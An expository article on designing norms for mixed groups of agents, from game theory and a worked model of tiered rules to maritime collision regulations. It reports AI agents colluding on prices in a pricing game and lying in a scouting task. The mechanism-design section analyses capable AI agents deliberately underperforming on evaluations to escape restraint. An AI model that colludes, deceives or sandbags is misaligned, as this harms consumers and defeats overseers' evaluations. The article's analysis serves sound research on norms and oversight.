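# Designing Shared Norms for Agents with Different Capabilities, Risk Tolerances and Objectives

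## What a shared norm is, and the ways agents differ

A norm is a rule or expectation about behaviour that the members of a group share and usually enforce with some sanction. Some norms are written into law, but many are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) includes the unwritten rules for how close to stand to someone in conversation. The group's members are agents, meaning anything that can choose actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a firm, or an AI system that works through a task on its own.

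Agents in real groups differ more than theories of norms often assume. Lorries and cyclists share roads, and a software project may now take contributions from people, simple scripts and AI agents from several developers. Researchers in law and economics and, more recently, computer science study how far one set of norms can serve such mixed groups.

### Two small games

Two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must keep to the left or to the right. Each receives a payoff of 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses these payoffs to introduce the kind of problem that the philosopher David Lewis analysed in 1969. Both keeping left and both keeping right are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver gains by switching alone. The two equilibria serve everyone equally well, so which one a country ends up with is largely an accident of history.

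Lewis called such an answer a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his conditions: everyone conforms to the regularity and expects everyone else to; everyone wants general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform; and some other regularity would have served instead. All of this has to be common knowledge. Nobody needs to have agreed to anything. In David Hume's example, two men in a rowing boat fall into the same stroke without a word. But Lewis also requires that everyone have approximately the same preferences over the possible outcomes, and a mixed population may not meet that condition.

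Other situations reward an agent for breaking the very rule it wants others to keep. Two academics swap houses for a sabbatical, an example that the encyclopedia takes from the economist Robert Sugden. Each can look after the other's house (cooperate) or neglect it (defect). With illustrative numbers, one academic's payoffs look like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
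| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |
| Defect, when cooperators impose a sanction of 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows are a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent scores one point more by neglecting, whatever the other does, so both neglect and get 1 each, although mutual care would give them 2 each. Expecting the other to take care does not help, because an agent scores highest by neglecting when the other takes care.

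The last row adds a sanction, which is any penalty that others impose on an agent for breaking a norm, from lost reputation to a fine or removal. Here the injured academic tells the whole department. The sanction falls only on someone who defected against a cooperator, because a person who has wrecked the other's house can't credibly complain about their own. Mutual care is now stable, because defecting against a cooperator brings 1 instead of 2. Mutual neglect is also stable, so the game has two equilibria, like the one on the road, except that one of them is better for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents this change in the game as what a social norm does in the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, although Bicchieri puts more weight on expectations than on punishment. A court that imposed the same penalty on every defector would leave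 mutual care as the only stable outcome.

When members enforce a norm themselves, its survival depends on how many of them keep it. Let *p* be the chance that the other academic is a cooperator. Cooperating then has an average payoff of 2*p* and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds one half. The encyclopedia gives the example of a community with strict norms of honesty. A single thief meets hostility and may be excluded, but if a large group of thieves moves in, people stop expecting honesty and lose their reason to be honest, so the norm disappears.

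People often follow a norm even when nobody could catch them breaking it, so sanctions do not fully explain compliance. The same entry suggests that sanctions may matter most when a norm is new. Where they do matter, the useful quantity is the expected sanction, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the probability that someone imposes it. A sanction of 2 that is always imposed and a sanction of 4 that is imposed half the time have the same expected value, but they do not deter every agent equally, for reasons discussed below under risk.

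### How norms arise and how newcomers learn them

In computer science, a norm can be prescribed by a central authority or emerge from repeated interaction between agents, as *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) explains. By one common criterion, a norm has emerged once at least 90% of the agents choose the same action. Prescribed norms used to be formal rules that a machine could read and check. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes norms among agents built on large language models (programs trained to predict text) as mostly sentences in ordinary language whose force depends on context. Such norms are easy to issue but harder to verify than formal rules.

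The second route works for such agents as well. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses an experiment by Ashery and colleagues with 24 language-model agents. In each round, randomly paired agents each chose a name from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the names matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and nobody told it that a wider population existed. The populations still settled on a shared name, which varied from run to run. The experimenters set the payoffs, so the result shows that language models can sustain a convention when matching is rewarded, but not which norms they would form without a score to maximise. Even after a population has settled on a name, a small minority that keeps choosing another can switch the whole population to it once the minority passes a critical size.

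Anagnou and Salge count the shared name as a norm because it passes three tests. The group has a regular pattern of behavior; its members maintain the pattern by affecting something the others act as if they care about; and a different group in similar conditions could have settled on a different pattern. Animals in dry country that all drink at one water hole fail the second test because they behave alike only because of where the water is, and no animal's reaction keeps the others there.

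A newcomer has to watch others to work out which regularities in their behavior are norms. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built a simulated orchard with a river that needed cleaning. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as staying away from apples on another's territory. A fourth agent started with 68 candidate rules and considered each one improbable. It assumed that the others shared some set of norms, and it raised the probability of a rule whenever their actions made more sense under that rule than under self-interest alone. Within 300 steps it had learned most of the five norms.

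Its mistakes are instructive for a mixed population. One norm obliged the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, which meant running after the cleaner to hand them over. The farmer often failed, and the learner, whose confidence in the rule averaged only 0.4 at the end, tended to conclude that no such rule existed. It also believed in too many rules. It found 83% of the norms in force, but only about a third of the rules it had come to accept were among them. When Oldenburg and Tan replaced old agents with ignorant young ones, a prohibition that applied to everybody survived even with lifespans of 50 steps. Duties attached to a single role were not reliably passed on at 600, partly because a young agent had so few others in its role to watch. (The agents also redrew the norms they would follow every ten steps, which interrupted long tasks.)

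### A population of copies

If differences between agents make norms hard to share, identical agents should find sharing them easy. They fully satisfy Lewis's clause about preferences, and they would do well on the narrow road because two copies that reason the same way pick the same side.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes cases where similar behavior was less convenient. Thirty agents running on one model came online at the same time to build a computer game together. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, with exactly the same name. This is not a norm by Anagnou and Salge's tests, because the similarity came from the shared model and no agent's reaction maintained it. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded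 it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another all arrived at the same strategy and defected at the same time.

Some difference between agents can help them coordinate, because some situations require them to act differently. When a phone call cuts out, one person has to ring back while the other waits. If both ring back, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody talks. Copies of the same agent are badly placed to solve this problem because each reaches the same conclusion. A norm for copies therefore has to break the tie, for instance by letting the agent with the lowest number go first.

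Similarity between agents can also lead them to coordinate at someone else's expense. Anthropic placed three to eight profit-seeking agents with identical costs in a pricing game. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings when they had no direct channel. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models, but still to behave more alike than people would.

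### Four differences

An agent's capability is what it can do, and therefore how easily it can comply with a norm or get around it. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, swarms of 80 agents running on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, and left most of them unresolved. Newer models closed most of the changes they opened. A rule against proposing new changes before settling old ones would slow the newer agents only a little but bring the older ones nearly to a halt. Capability can also determine who gains under a rule that everyone obeys. Researchers can examine this possibility in Project Deal, a market where strong and weak AI models bargain under the same rules.

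Risk attitude is how an agent ranks a certain outcome against a gamble with the same average value. AI models differ measurably in their risk attitudes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) offered models hypothetical choices between a sure sum and an even chance of a smaller or a larger one, to estimate the sure sum at which each model was indifferent. For a gamble between $5 million and $15 million, that sum was about $7.6 million for Claude Sonnet 5, or 24% below the gamble's average value. It was about 15% below the average for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 8% below for GPT-5.6 Sol, and close to the average for Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B. The gaps were much smaller at stakes of $10, so a test with only small sums would have missed most of the difference. Newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral than their predecessors, with Opus 5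 as the main exception. The paper cautions that answers to hypothetical lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

Some evidence suggests that these dispositions carry over between tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and 100 people on decisions about steering a drone, triaging patients and investing money. It recorded how dangerous each situation seemed to the agent separately from what the agent did, to distinguish misjudging a risk from accepting it. Five of the six models kept the same order from cautious to bold in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models' risk attitudes also covered a narrower range than the people's.

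In the house swap, when *p* is exactly one half, cooperating is an even gamble between 0 and 2, and defecting brings a certain 1. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent. A cautious agent with the same payoffs and beliefs defects, and keeps defecting until it is much more confident that its neighbours will cooperate. When the punishment is the uncertain part, caution favours cooperation instead, because the penalty of 4 imposed half the time deters a cautious agent more than the certain penalty of 2.

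An objective is what an agent, or the person it acts for, is trying to achieve. Agents with different objectives can still share a norm. Suppose two people want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. If they meet, the one whose favourite restaurant it is gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they miss each other, both get 0. If each chooses at random independently, with probabilities that give neither a reason to change, each gets only 2/3 on average. If both follow a single coin toss, each gets 3/2 on average. A traffic light coordinates drivers in the same way. The coin toss works because both people would rather meet than not. When one agent's success means another's failure, as in Anthropic's experiment with AI agents that had incompatible instructions for one codebase, no coin toss can satisfy both.

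Agents also differ in whether they act in good faith, which is separate from what their objectives are. A bad-faith actor uses or evades a norm to defeat the norm's purpose. A driver who stages collisions at junctions, relying on the right-of-way rule to put the blame on the victim, is acting in bad faith even though he may break no traffic rule. A driver who runs a red light to reach a hospital only has an unusual objective. Weaker agents are more vulnerable to bad faith. Anthropic had models choose routes based on the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. As that scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

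An observer can easily mistake the four for one another. A farmer who has not paid the cleaner may be too slow to catch up, may be gambling that nobody will notice, may have a more urgent use for the apples, or may be trying to ruin the arrangement. Each explanation calls for a different response, and a heavier sanction is a poor response to a farmer who is too slow.

### One norm for the strongest and the weakest

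A single norm may not be both simple enough for the least capable agent to follow and strict enough to restrain the most capable one. Suppose the operator of Anthropic's overloaded job system wanted a norm to protect it. Even a crude script could obey a limit of one request per second, but a capable agent could open a thousand accounts, obey the limit on each, and still overload the system. The operator might instead require every agent to forecast the load, explain its need and negotiate for a slot. That could restrain the capable agent, but the script can do none of these things and would have to drop out, even if it sends only one harmless request an hour.

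Both of these are uniform norms, with one requirement for every agent alike. The obvious escape is a tiered norm, whose requirements depend on the class an agent belongs to. But then somebody has to tell the classes apart, a strong agent may pass itself off as a weak one, and newcomers have fewer examples to learn from, as the forgotten duties in Oldenburg and Tan's orchard suggest. Whether the escape is worth its price depends on the case, and five questions allow very different cases to be compared:

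1. Which differences matter? A gap in capability that is decisive in bargaining may be irrelevant to keeping left.
2. Can anyone observe them? A requirement that depends on an agent's class is only as good as the evidence of class.
3. Who bears the duty? It may fall on every agent equally, on the one best able to carry it, or on the person or company behind the agent.
4. How do agents game the norm? Gaming means meeting the letter of a norm, or exploiting its enforcement, while defeating its purpose.
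5. What repairs it? The remedy may be a different requirement, a larger or likelier sanction, better information, or a change to the setting that makes the breach impossible.

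## What one rule costs when agents are unequal: a worked model

When a group asks the same of everyone, how much it loses depends on how unequal its members are and how heavily it can punish them. The example below calculates this loss for an invented group, using round numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

Several agents submit changes to a shared software project. Before submitting, an agent can take some amount of care *x*, for instance by testing its change. This care gives the other agents a benefit of *x* and lowers the agent's own payoff by *x*²/(2*a*), where *a* is the agent's ability. Each further unit of care lowers that payoff by more than the one before, and the reduction is smaller for a strong agent than for a weak one. Half the agents are weak (*a* = 1) and half are strong (*a* = 4).

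The project's maintainers set a required level of care and fine any agent that falls short. The expected fine is 1, whether the agent misses narrowly or takes no care at all. Each fine is a transfer to someone else in the group, so fines cancel out of the group's average. For now, the agents are risk-neutral and obey whenever obeying costs no more than the expected fine.

| Norm | Weak agent's care | Strong agent's care | Average net gain per agent |
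|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care for each agent | 1 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Uniform norm of 1.6, if all obey | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Uniform norm of 1.6, once weak agents violate it | 0 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| Uniform norm of 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.79 |
| Uniform norm of 2.83 | 0 | 2.83 | 0.91 |
| Two tiers, verified ability | 1 | 2.83 | 1.16 |
| Two tiers, self-declared ability | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

### One requirement for everybody

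Extra care is worthwhile as long as it benefits others more than it costs the agent. One more unit benefits others by 1 and costs the agent about *x*/*a*, so the ideal level is *x* = *a*. That level is 1 for a weak agent, with a net benefit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and 4 for a strong agent, with a net benefit of 4 − 2 = 2. The average net benefit is 1.25.

A uniform norm sets the same *x* for every agent. If everyone obeys it, the average cost is 0.3125*x*², halfway between *x*²/2 and *x*²/8. The net gain, *x* − 0.3125*x*², is highest at *x* = 1.6, where it is 0.80. That is more than a third below the ideal gain, even with full compliance.

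But weak agents will break this rule, because taking care of 1.6 would lower their payoff by 1.28, while a violation lowers it by only 1. The penalty is the same however far they fall short, so they take no care at all. Strong agents still comply, since doing so lowers their payoff by only 0.32. Each strong agent adds 1.28 and weak agents add nothing, so the average over the whole group falls to 0.64.

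The maintainers could lower the requirement until weak agents comply, at *x* = 1.41, where *x*²/2 = 1. The average then recovers to 0.79. Or they could accept that weak agents won't comply and raise the requirement to the highest level strong agents will meet, at *x* = 2.83, where *x*²/8 = 1. Each strong agent then adds 1.83 and each weak agent adds nothing. The average is 0.91, which is higher than when everyone complies, even though half the population always breaks the norm.

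The strict norm is unfair in a way the average doesn't show. A weak agent would have to spend 4 to comply, four times the sanction, so it pays the fine every time. The weak half of the group therefore pays all the fines, for not doing something that was never a sensible choice for them. The strict norm's higher average also depends entirely on those fines. Total care is the same under both norms, because 2.83 from half the agents equals 1.41 from all of them, and its benefit, spread evenly, is 1.41 each. Under the strict norm every agent also bears a burden of 1, the strong in care and the weak in fines, which leaves each with 0.41. The other 0.50 in the average of 0.91 is revenue from the fines. If the strong agents receive it, they get 1.41 each while the weak stay at 0.41. If the sanction is a lost reputation or a ban instead of a fine, nobody receives anything, and the average is 0.41,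 well below the lenient norm's.

Maintainers who can measure care precisely can improve on these uniform rules by making the fine depend on the shortfall. Suppose they charge 0.5 for each unit by which an agent falls short of 2, so an agent that takes no care still pays 1. A strong agent now chooses a care level of 2, while a weak agent chooses 0.5 and pays the fine on the rest. The average is 0.94, slightly above that of the strict norm, and every agent contributes something, though weak agents still pay all the fines.

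### Tiers and the advantage of looking weak

If the maintainers test each agent and require 1 from the weak and 2.83 from the strong, everybody complies and the average rises to 1.16. This still falls short of the ideal because the sanction is too small. A strong agent would lose 2 by meeting a care level of 4, so it prefers to accept the sanction of 1. The gain over the strict uniform norm is 0.25 per agent, so the tests are worthwhile only if they use up less than that.

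If the maintainers skip the tests and ask agents to declare their own ability, strong agents have a reason to lie. A strong agent spends 1 on care if it admits its strength, but only 0.125 if it claims to be weak. Every agent then ends up in the lenient tier, and the average is 0.69, compared with 0.79 under a single norm of 1.41, so self-declared tiers are worse here than no tiers.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory of incentives for AI agents on the premise that an agent can deliberately underperform in a test but cannot pass one that is beyond its capability. In one example, a designer evaluates an agent and then decides which actions to permit. The designer knows neither the agent's capability nor its bias, meaning the gap between the action it prefers and the action the designer wants. If more capable agents are less biased,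 the designer can do as well as if both were known. If more capable agents are more biased, the evaluation doesn't help, and the best the designer can do is offer every agent the same set of permitted actions.

The difference is what an agent gains by revealing its ability. Strong agents have a reason to show what they can do when the designer wants to give them more freedom, and weak agents cannot imitate them. But if the designer wants to restrain strong agents, they have a reason to hide their ability. The two-tier norm is like the second case, because a strong agent that reveals its ability gets only a heavier duty. The maintainers could change that by attaching a privilege to the strict tier, such as faster review of the agent's changes.

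They could also make the lenient tier less attractive. A menu is a choice of requirements built so that each type of agent prefers the one meant for it. Levels of care alone cannot form a menu in this example, since both types prefer the lower number. The lenient tier needs some added limit, and the size of that limit follows from two conditions:

- A strong agent must not gain by choosing the lenient tier. It would spend 0.125 there and spends 1 in the strict tier, so the limit has to cost it at least 0.875.
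- A weak agent must still prefer the lenient tier to breaking the norm. It spends 0.5 on care and would lose 1 by violating, so the limit may cost it at most 0.5.

The limit must therefore hurt strong agents more than weak ones. A cap of one submission a day might do so, if weak agents rarely submit more than that and strong agents would like to submit dozens. It would not screen out a strong agent that seldom submits anything. Opt-in capital ratios for small banks are a menu of this kind. If the limit leaves each weak agent 0.5 worse off and benefits nobody, the average drops from 1.16 to 0.91, and the menu is no better than the strict norm.

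A flat fee for entering the lenient tier cannot meet both conditions alone, because every agent pays the same amount. It can work if the maintainers also relax the strict tier. With a fee of 0.5 and a strict requirement of 2.24, a strong agent bears a cost of 0.625 in either tier and gains nothing by lying. The average is then 1.06 if the fee, like the fine, goes to somebody in the group. The maintainers can therefore recover most of the benefit of verified tiers without testing anyone, although a weak agent's total cost is 1, twice that under verified tiers.

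This kind of design is still new for AI agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) lists contracts that lead agents to reveal their capabilities among the field's open questions. Bergemann, Koh and Morris partly answer this question in deliberately simplified settings.

### Rare heavy fines and frequent light ones

The maintainers could set the expected sanction at 1 by catching every violation and imposing a penalty of 1, or by catching one violation in ten and imposing a penalty of 10. The second method requires much less inspection but, like the uncertain penalty in the house swap, deters some agents more than others.

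Economists often describe risk attitude with an exponential utility function, in which a single coefficient *r* measures caution. A positive *r* means that the agent dislikes gambles, and a negative *r* means that it likes them. A certain loss of *L* is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 when

e^(*rL*) = 0.9 + 0.1 × e^(10*r*).

When *r* = 0, the certain loss is the average, 1. Solving for *L* gives the figures below. The last two columns show the strictest norm each type of agent would obey, which is the *x* at which *x*²/(2*a*) equals *L*.

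| Risk attitude | Equivalent certain loss | Strictest norm a weak agent obeys | Strictest norm a strong agent obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (*r* = 0.2) | 2.47 | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| Neutral (*r* = 0) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Bold (*r* = −0.2) | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

The same fine deters the cautious agent more than five times as strongly as the bold one. Under a norm of 2, a cautious weak agent complies and a bold strong agent does not, although care costs the strong agent only a quarter as much. Maintainers who judged ability by compliance would wrongly rank the weak agent as more able. Even with verified tiers, a bold weak agent would not comply, because it would rather risk the fine than spend 0.5 on the lenient requirement.

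A fine of 1 that is certain to be imposed deters agents with all three risk attitudes equally, because it involves no risk. When risk attitudes vary and nobody can observe them, this is a reason to spend money on catching more violations instead of raising the fine.

AI models also differ in risk attitude, as the tests with hypothetical lotteries showed. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits the exponential form, along with many others, to the choices of language models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between assets that differed in expected return and risk. All twelve were risk-averse, to degrees that varied by developer. This suggests that agents like the one in the table's bold row may be rare among models with default settings. They could become more common, because Buchanan and Foster also retrained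 an open model towards chosen levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched those targets. A developer can therefore choose how strongly a rare, heavy fine will deter an agent.

Buchanan and Foster found that the models ranked options fairly consistently, but the strength of a preference could change when an option moved to another place in the list or when the list gained a third, plainly worse option. Such changes alter a choice only when the agent is close to indifferent, and the norms of 1.41 and 2.83 make an agent exactly indifferent. Maintainers who want reliable compliance should therefore ask for somewhat less than the calculation allows.

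### Finding a norm that works

The maintainers had to choose only one or two numbers. Most real norms combine many permissions and prohibitions, and finding a good combination is hard even when all the agents are alike and obedient.

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) gave the problem its classic form. It defines a social law as a specification of which actions are forbidden in which situations. It then designates some situations as ones that agents may need to reach, and calls a law useful if an agent can always get from any of these to any other by legal actions, whatever legal actions the others take. A law can fail this test by forbidding so little that other agents can block the way, or so much that an agent has no legal route.

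Their example is a group of robots on a square grid. Robots that cannot sense one another will never collide if they all keep moving along one winding path through every square. But on a 100 by 100 grid, a robot may need almost 10,000 moves to reach the square just behind it. Robots that can detect others one square away can use a much better law, with one-way lanes and priority at junctions. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, each trip then takes roughly 200 time steps longer than it would on an empty grid. But a robot without sensors could not give way at a junction, so the group would have to either exclude it or go back to the winding path. The least capable member can therefore determine which law everyone can use.

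Differences in preferred speed are easier to handle. Shoham and Tennenholtz assign different speeds to different lanes, and each robot uses the lane closest to the speed it prefers. Robots can choose from this menu of lanes without added limits, because a fast robot gains nothing by pretending to be slow. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave aside robots that physically cannot keep up with the others.

Finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A law that simply allows or forbids each of 30 actions can take about a billion forms, and if it may treat two classes of agent differently, the number rises to about a billion billion. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved NP-completeness for identical agents under identical constraints. Allowing agents to differ cannot make the general problem easier, because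 identical agents are a special case. However, a designer has to solve the problem only once, before the agents start work. The problem also becomes tractable when an agent's situation breaks down into a few separate components, such as a robot's position and the state of its arm, and only a few laws apply to each.

Learning norms from experience does not remove the difficulty. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) start from records of what agents did, each marked as a good or bad outcome, and seek a norm that the agents broke in every bad record and in none of the good ones. For instance, a traffic authority cannot usefully prohibit collisions, because no driver directly controls whether one happens. But records might show that collisions follow high speed, which a norm can prohibit. Finding such a norm is also NP-complete,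 and so is finding the smallest change that makes an existing norm fit the records. Sometimes no norm of the kind they study fits.

When several useful laws exist, the designer must choose one, and unequal agents may be better off under different ones. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) compares two criteria. A minimal law forbids no more than necessary, which leaves agents free to adapt. A simple law requires agents to distinguish as few situations as possible, so that simple agents can follow it. For robots on a circular track, "always move clockwise" is as simple as a law can be, but it forbids harmless behaviour such as standing still when no robot is close behind. A law that permits this requires every robot to look around first. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that no useful law for the circular track is both simple and minimal, although one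 exists for the square grid. Where the two criteria conflict, a simple law suits weak agents but denies strong ones freedom that they could have used safely.

### When some agents disobey

These results assume that every agent obeys. That is reasonable when one company builds all the robots. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that agents from different designers may find some laws irrational to follow. The weak agents facing the norm of 1.6 are an example.

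In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) therefore ask which agents must comply for a norm to achieve its purpose. A group is sufficient if its compliance achieves the purpose whatever the other agents do, and necessary if the purpose fails whenever any member disobeys.

In their example, Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan (*a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in the original) share one printer, two scanners and three computers. Ann needs the printer and a computer, Bob the printer and a scanner, Carol a scanner and a computer, and Dan only a scanner. The norm requires anyone who holds everything they need to release it at their next turn, so that everyone repeatedly gets what they need. Ann and Bob's compliance is necessary, because either of them could keep the only printer for ever. It is not sufficient, because Carol and Dan could keep both scanners. The norm works if Carol or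 Dan also complies.

Ågotnes and colleagues also define a norm's resilience as the largest number of agents who can violate it, whoever they are, without making it fail. Here it is zero, even though the norm would still work if only Carol or only Dan violated it. If Ann leaves, it rises to one. If all four stay but each needs only a computer, it rises to two, because there are three computers and the two agents who comply can share the last one. The compliance rate can therefore be a poor guide, since three of the four people obeying is enough when Dan is the violator but not when Bob is. Bob is critical because he needs the printer, not because of any special ability. If the group can watch only two people, it should watch the two who use the printer.

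In the worked model, no agent is critical in this way. Each agent's care adds its own benefit, so if one agent violates the norm, the group loses only that agent's contribution. Under many other norms, a single violation does more harm. For example, a rule against sharing a password fails completely the first time somebody breaks it.

### Which norms last

A norm may also erode as agents copy whoever is doing better. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) simulates this with cars at a junction. A car scores 0 for colliding, 1 for driving on safely and 0.7 for stopping safely. Each norm spreads or shrinks depending on whether its followers score above or below the average. If half the cars never give way and half give way to the right, their followers score 0.25 and 0.6 respectively, and the share of cars that give way rises to about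 59% in the next round. A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly all cars follow it, none can do better by switching. Where one of two cars had to stop, the populations settled on giving way to the right in 49% of runs and to the left in the other 51%.

Morales and colleagues then varied the score for a safe stop, which set how heavily delay counted against a crash. When a stop was worth nothing, the cars settled on never giving way, and their norms prevented no collisions. When it was worth 0.7 or 0.8, the norms prevented up to 93% of collisions. When it was worth as much as driving on, all the cars gave way to each other and stood still indefinitely. The stable norm therefore depended on the cars' preferences and was a bad one at both extremes. Because all the cars in a run had the same preferences, the experiment doesn't show what a mixture of hurried and patient drivers would settle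 on.

A more recent simulation in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (Mengesha, Sun and Roy, 2026) does use a mixed population of 200 agents, with different levels of risk aversion and rationality. Rationality here means how reliably an agent picks the option that is better for it. The agents could change the game they played as well as their moves, and a norm was the type of game the population settled into. In the underlying mathematical model, risk-neutral populations moved towards games in which both players gain by coordinating, while risk-averse ones moved towards the prisoner's dilemma and other games that reward defection. When the agents also felt losses more keenly than gains of the same size, populations returned to coordination.

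Cooperation and average payoffs were highest at an intermediate level of rationality, while very rational and very risk-averse populations could get stuck in games with low payoffs. A population with varied agents earned less in total than one with the same average traits and no variation, and the more rational agents were more likely to end up rich. These results come from simulated agents, and Mengesha and colleagues leave the test against real behaviour to later work. Still, the results suggest a repair that the worked model would not reveal. If caution keeps a bad norm in place, insurance against losses may help more than trying to persuade people that cooperation is in their interest.

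### What the model leaves out

The worked model has only two types of agent, and their abilities never change. The maintainers can observe exactly how much care each agent takes, and they announce the required level in advance. Many institutions instead judge afterwards whether an agent was careful enough, as courts do in negligence cases.

All the agents in the model have the same objective, to keep their own costs down. An agent that wants the project to fail would gain from the violation itself as well as from the effort saved, so a fine of 1 may be far too small to deter it. The model also imposes the same sanction on every violator, whatever the reason. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose separating the detection of a violation from the assessment of its type. Their scheme sanctions some violators but also treats their disobedience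 as a signal that the norm may need reform. It sanctions trolls without giving them any influence on reform. Violations of the norm of 1.6 by weak agents should count as reform signals, because they are evidence that the requirement is too high for half the group.

The most basic assumption is that agents compare the loss from obeying with the loss from a violation. For language models, payoffs alone may not predict which norm emerges. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of twelve agents repeatedly decided how much to give one another. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. Over ten generations of the same game, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but the comparison still shows that identical incentives can lead to opposite norms.

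Agents may also not respond to a sanction as the worked model assumes. *Reading the Room* (2026) placed a newcomer agent in a community where it had to follow a local norm to access the others' reasoning. Language models picked up unnecessary behaviours along with the required one, even when the unnecessary behaviour carried an explicit penalty. The better a model was at following norms, the more of these behaviours it copied. Such an agent may keep incurring a penalty it could avoid without giving anything up, and calculating the right size of penalty will not help.

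## Collision rules at sea: duties set by ability to manoeuvre

The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) apply to every vessel on the high seas and in connected waters that seagoing ships can use. They cover supertankers, trawlers, dinghies and even seaplanes on the water. Under this tiered norm, vessels that can manoeuvre freely must keep clear of those that can't. In the worked model, self-declared tiers failed because strong agents passed themselves off as weak. Vessels also declare their own class, through the lights and shapes they display, but they have much less to gain by lying.

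### Who keeps clear of whom

Rule 18 sorts vessels that can see one another into classes. The table below follows the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*. A vessel must keep out of the way of any vessel in a higher row, except that Rule 18 sets no order between the top two rows. A fishing vessel has to do so only "so far as possible".

| Class | What puts a vessel in it | Distinctive lights at night | Shapes by day |
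|---|---|---|---|
| Not under command | An exceptional circumstance, such as failed steering, leaves it unable to manoeuvre as the rules require | Red over red | Two balls |
| Restricted in its ability to manoeuvre | Its work, such as dredging or laying cable | Red, white, red | Ball, diamond, ball |
| Engaged in fishing | Nets or other gear that restrict its movements | Green over white if trawling, otherwise red over white | Two cones, points together |
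| Sailing | Sails up and engine off | Sidelights and sternlight but no masthead light | None |
| Power-driven | Engine running | White masthead light | None |

A vessel's class depends on what it is doing at the time. A yacht that starts its engine becomes a power-driven vessel, even with its sails still up, and must hoist a cone, point down. An urgent purpose does not change a vessel's class. The American inland rules let boats on rescue or firefighting work flash red and yellow lights, but the lights give them no right of way.

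These classes measure ability crudely. In open water a 300-metre tanker must keep clear of a sailing dinghy, although the dinghy can turn in seconds and the tanker can't. Rule 9 corrects this in narrow channels, where a vessel under 20 metres long, or a sailing vessel of any length, must not impede a vessel that can safely navigate only within the channel. It must move early enough to leave the other vessel room. If a risk of collision arises anyway, it still has this duty, but the other vessel must also obey the ordinary steering rules. Outside channels, a ship with little water under its keel may show three red lights or a cylinder, and most other vessels must then avoid impeding it if they can.

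Two vessels of the same class need another rule to decide what each should do. If two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right). If their paths cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way. An overtaking vessel keeps clear whatever its class, so a yacht under sail must keep out of the way of a slow cargo ship that it is passing. A vessel in doubt about whether it is overtaking must assume that it is, so a mistake is more likely to result in both vessels taking care than in neither doing so.

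### The duty to hold course

The vessel with priority, called the stand-on vessel, also has duties under Rule 17. It must at first keep its course and speed so that the other vessel's crew can predict its movement. Once it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not taking appropriate action, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre to avoid a collision. It must do so once the two are so close that the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. Rule 17 gives no distances for these stages, so the officer on watch has to judge them.

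When two power-driven vessels are crossing, a stand-on vessel that acts early should not turn to port (left) for a vessel on its own port side. The give-way vessel may belatedly turn to starboard, and the two would then turn into each other's path.

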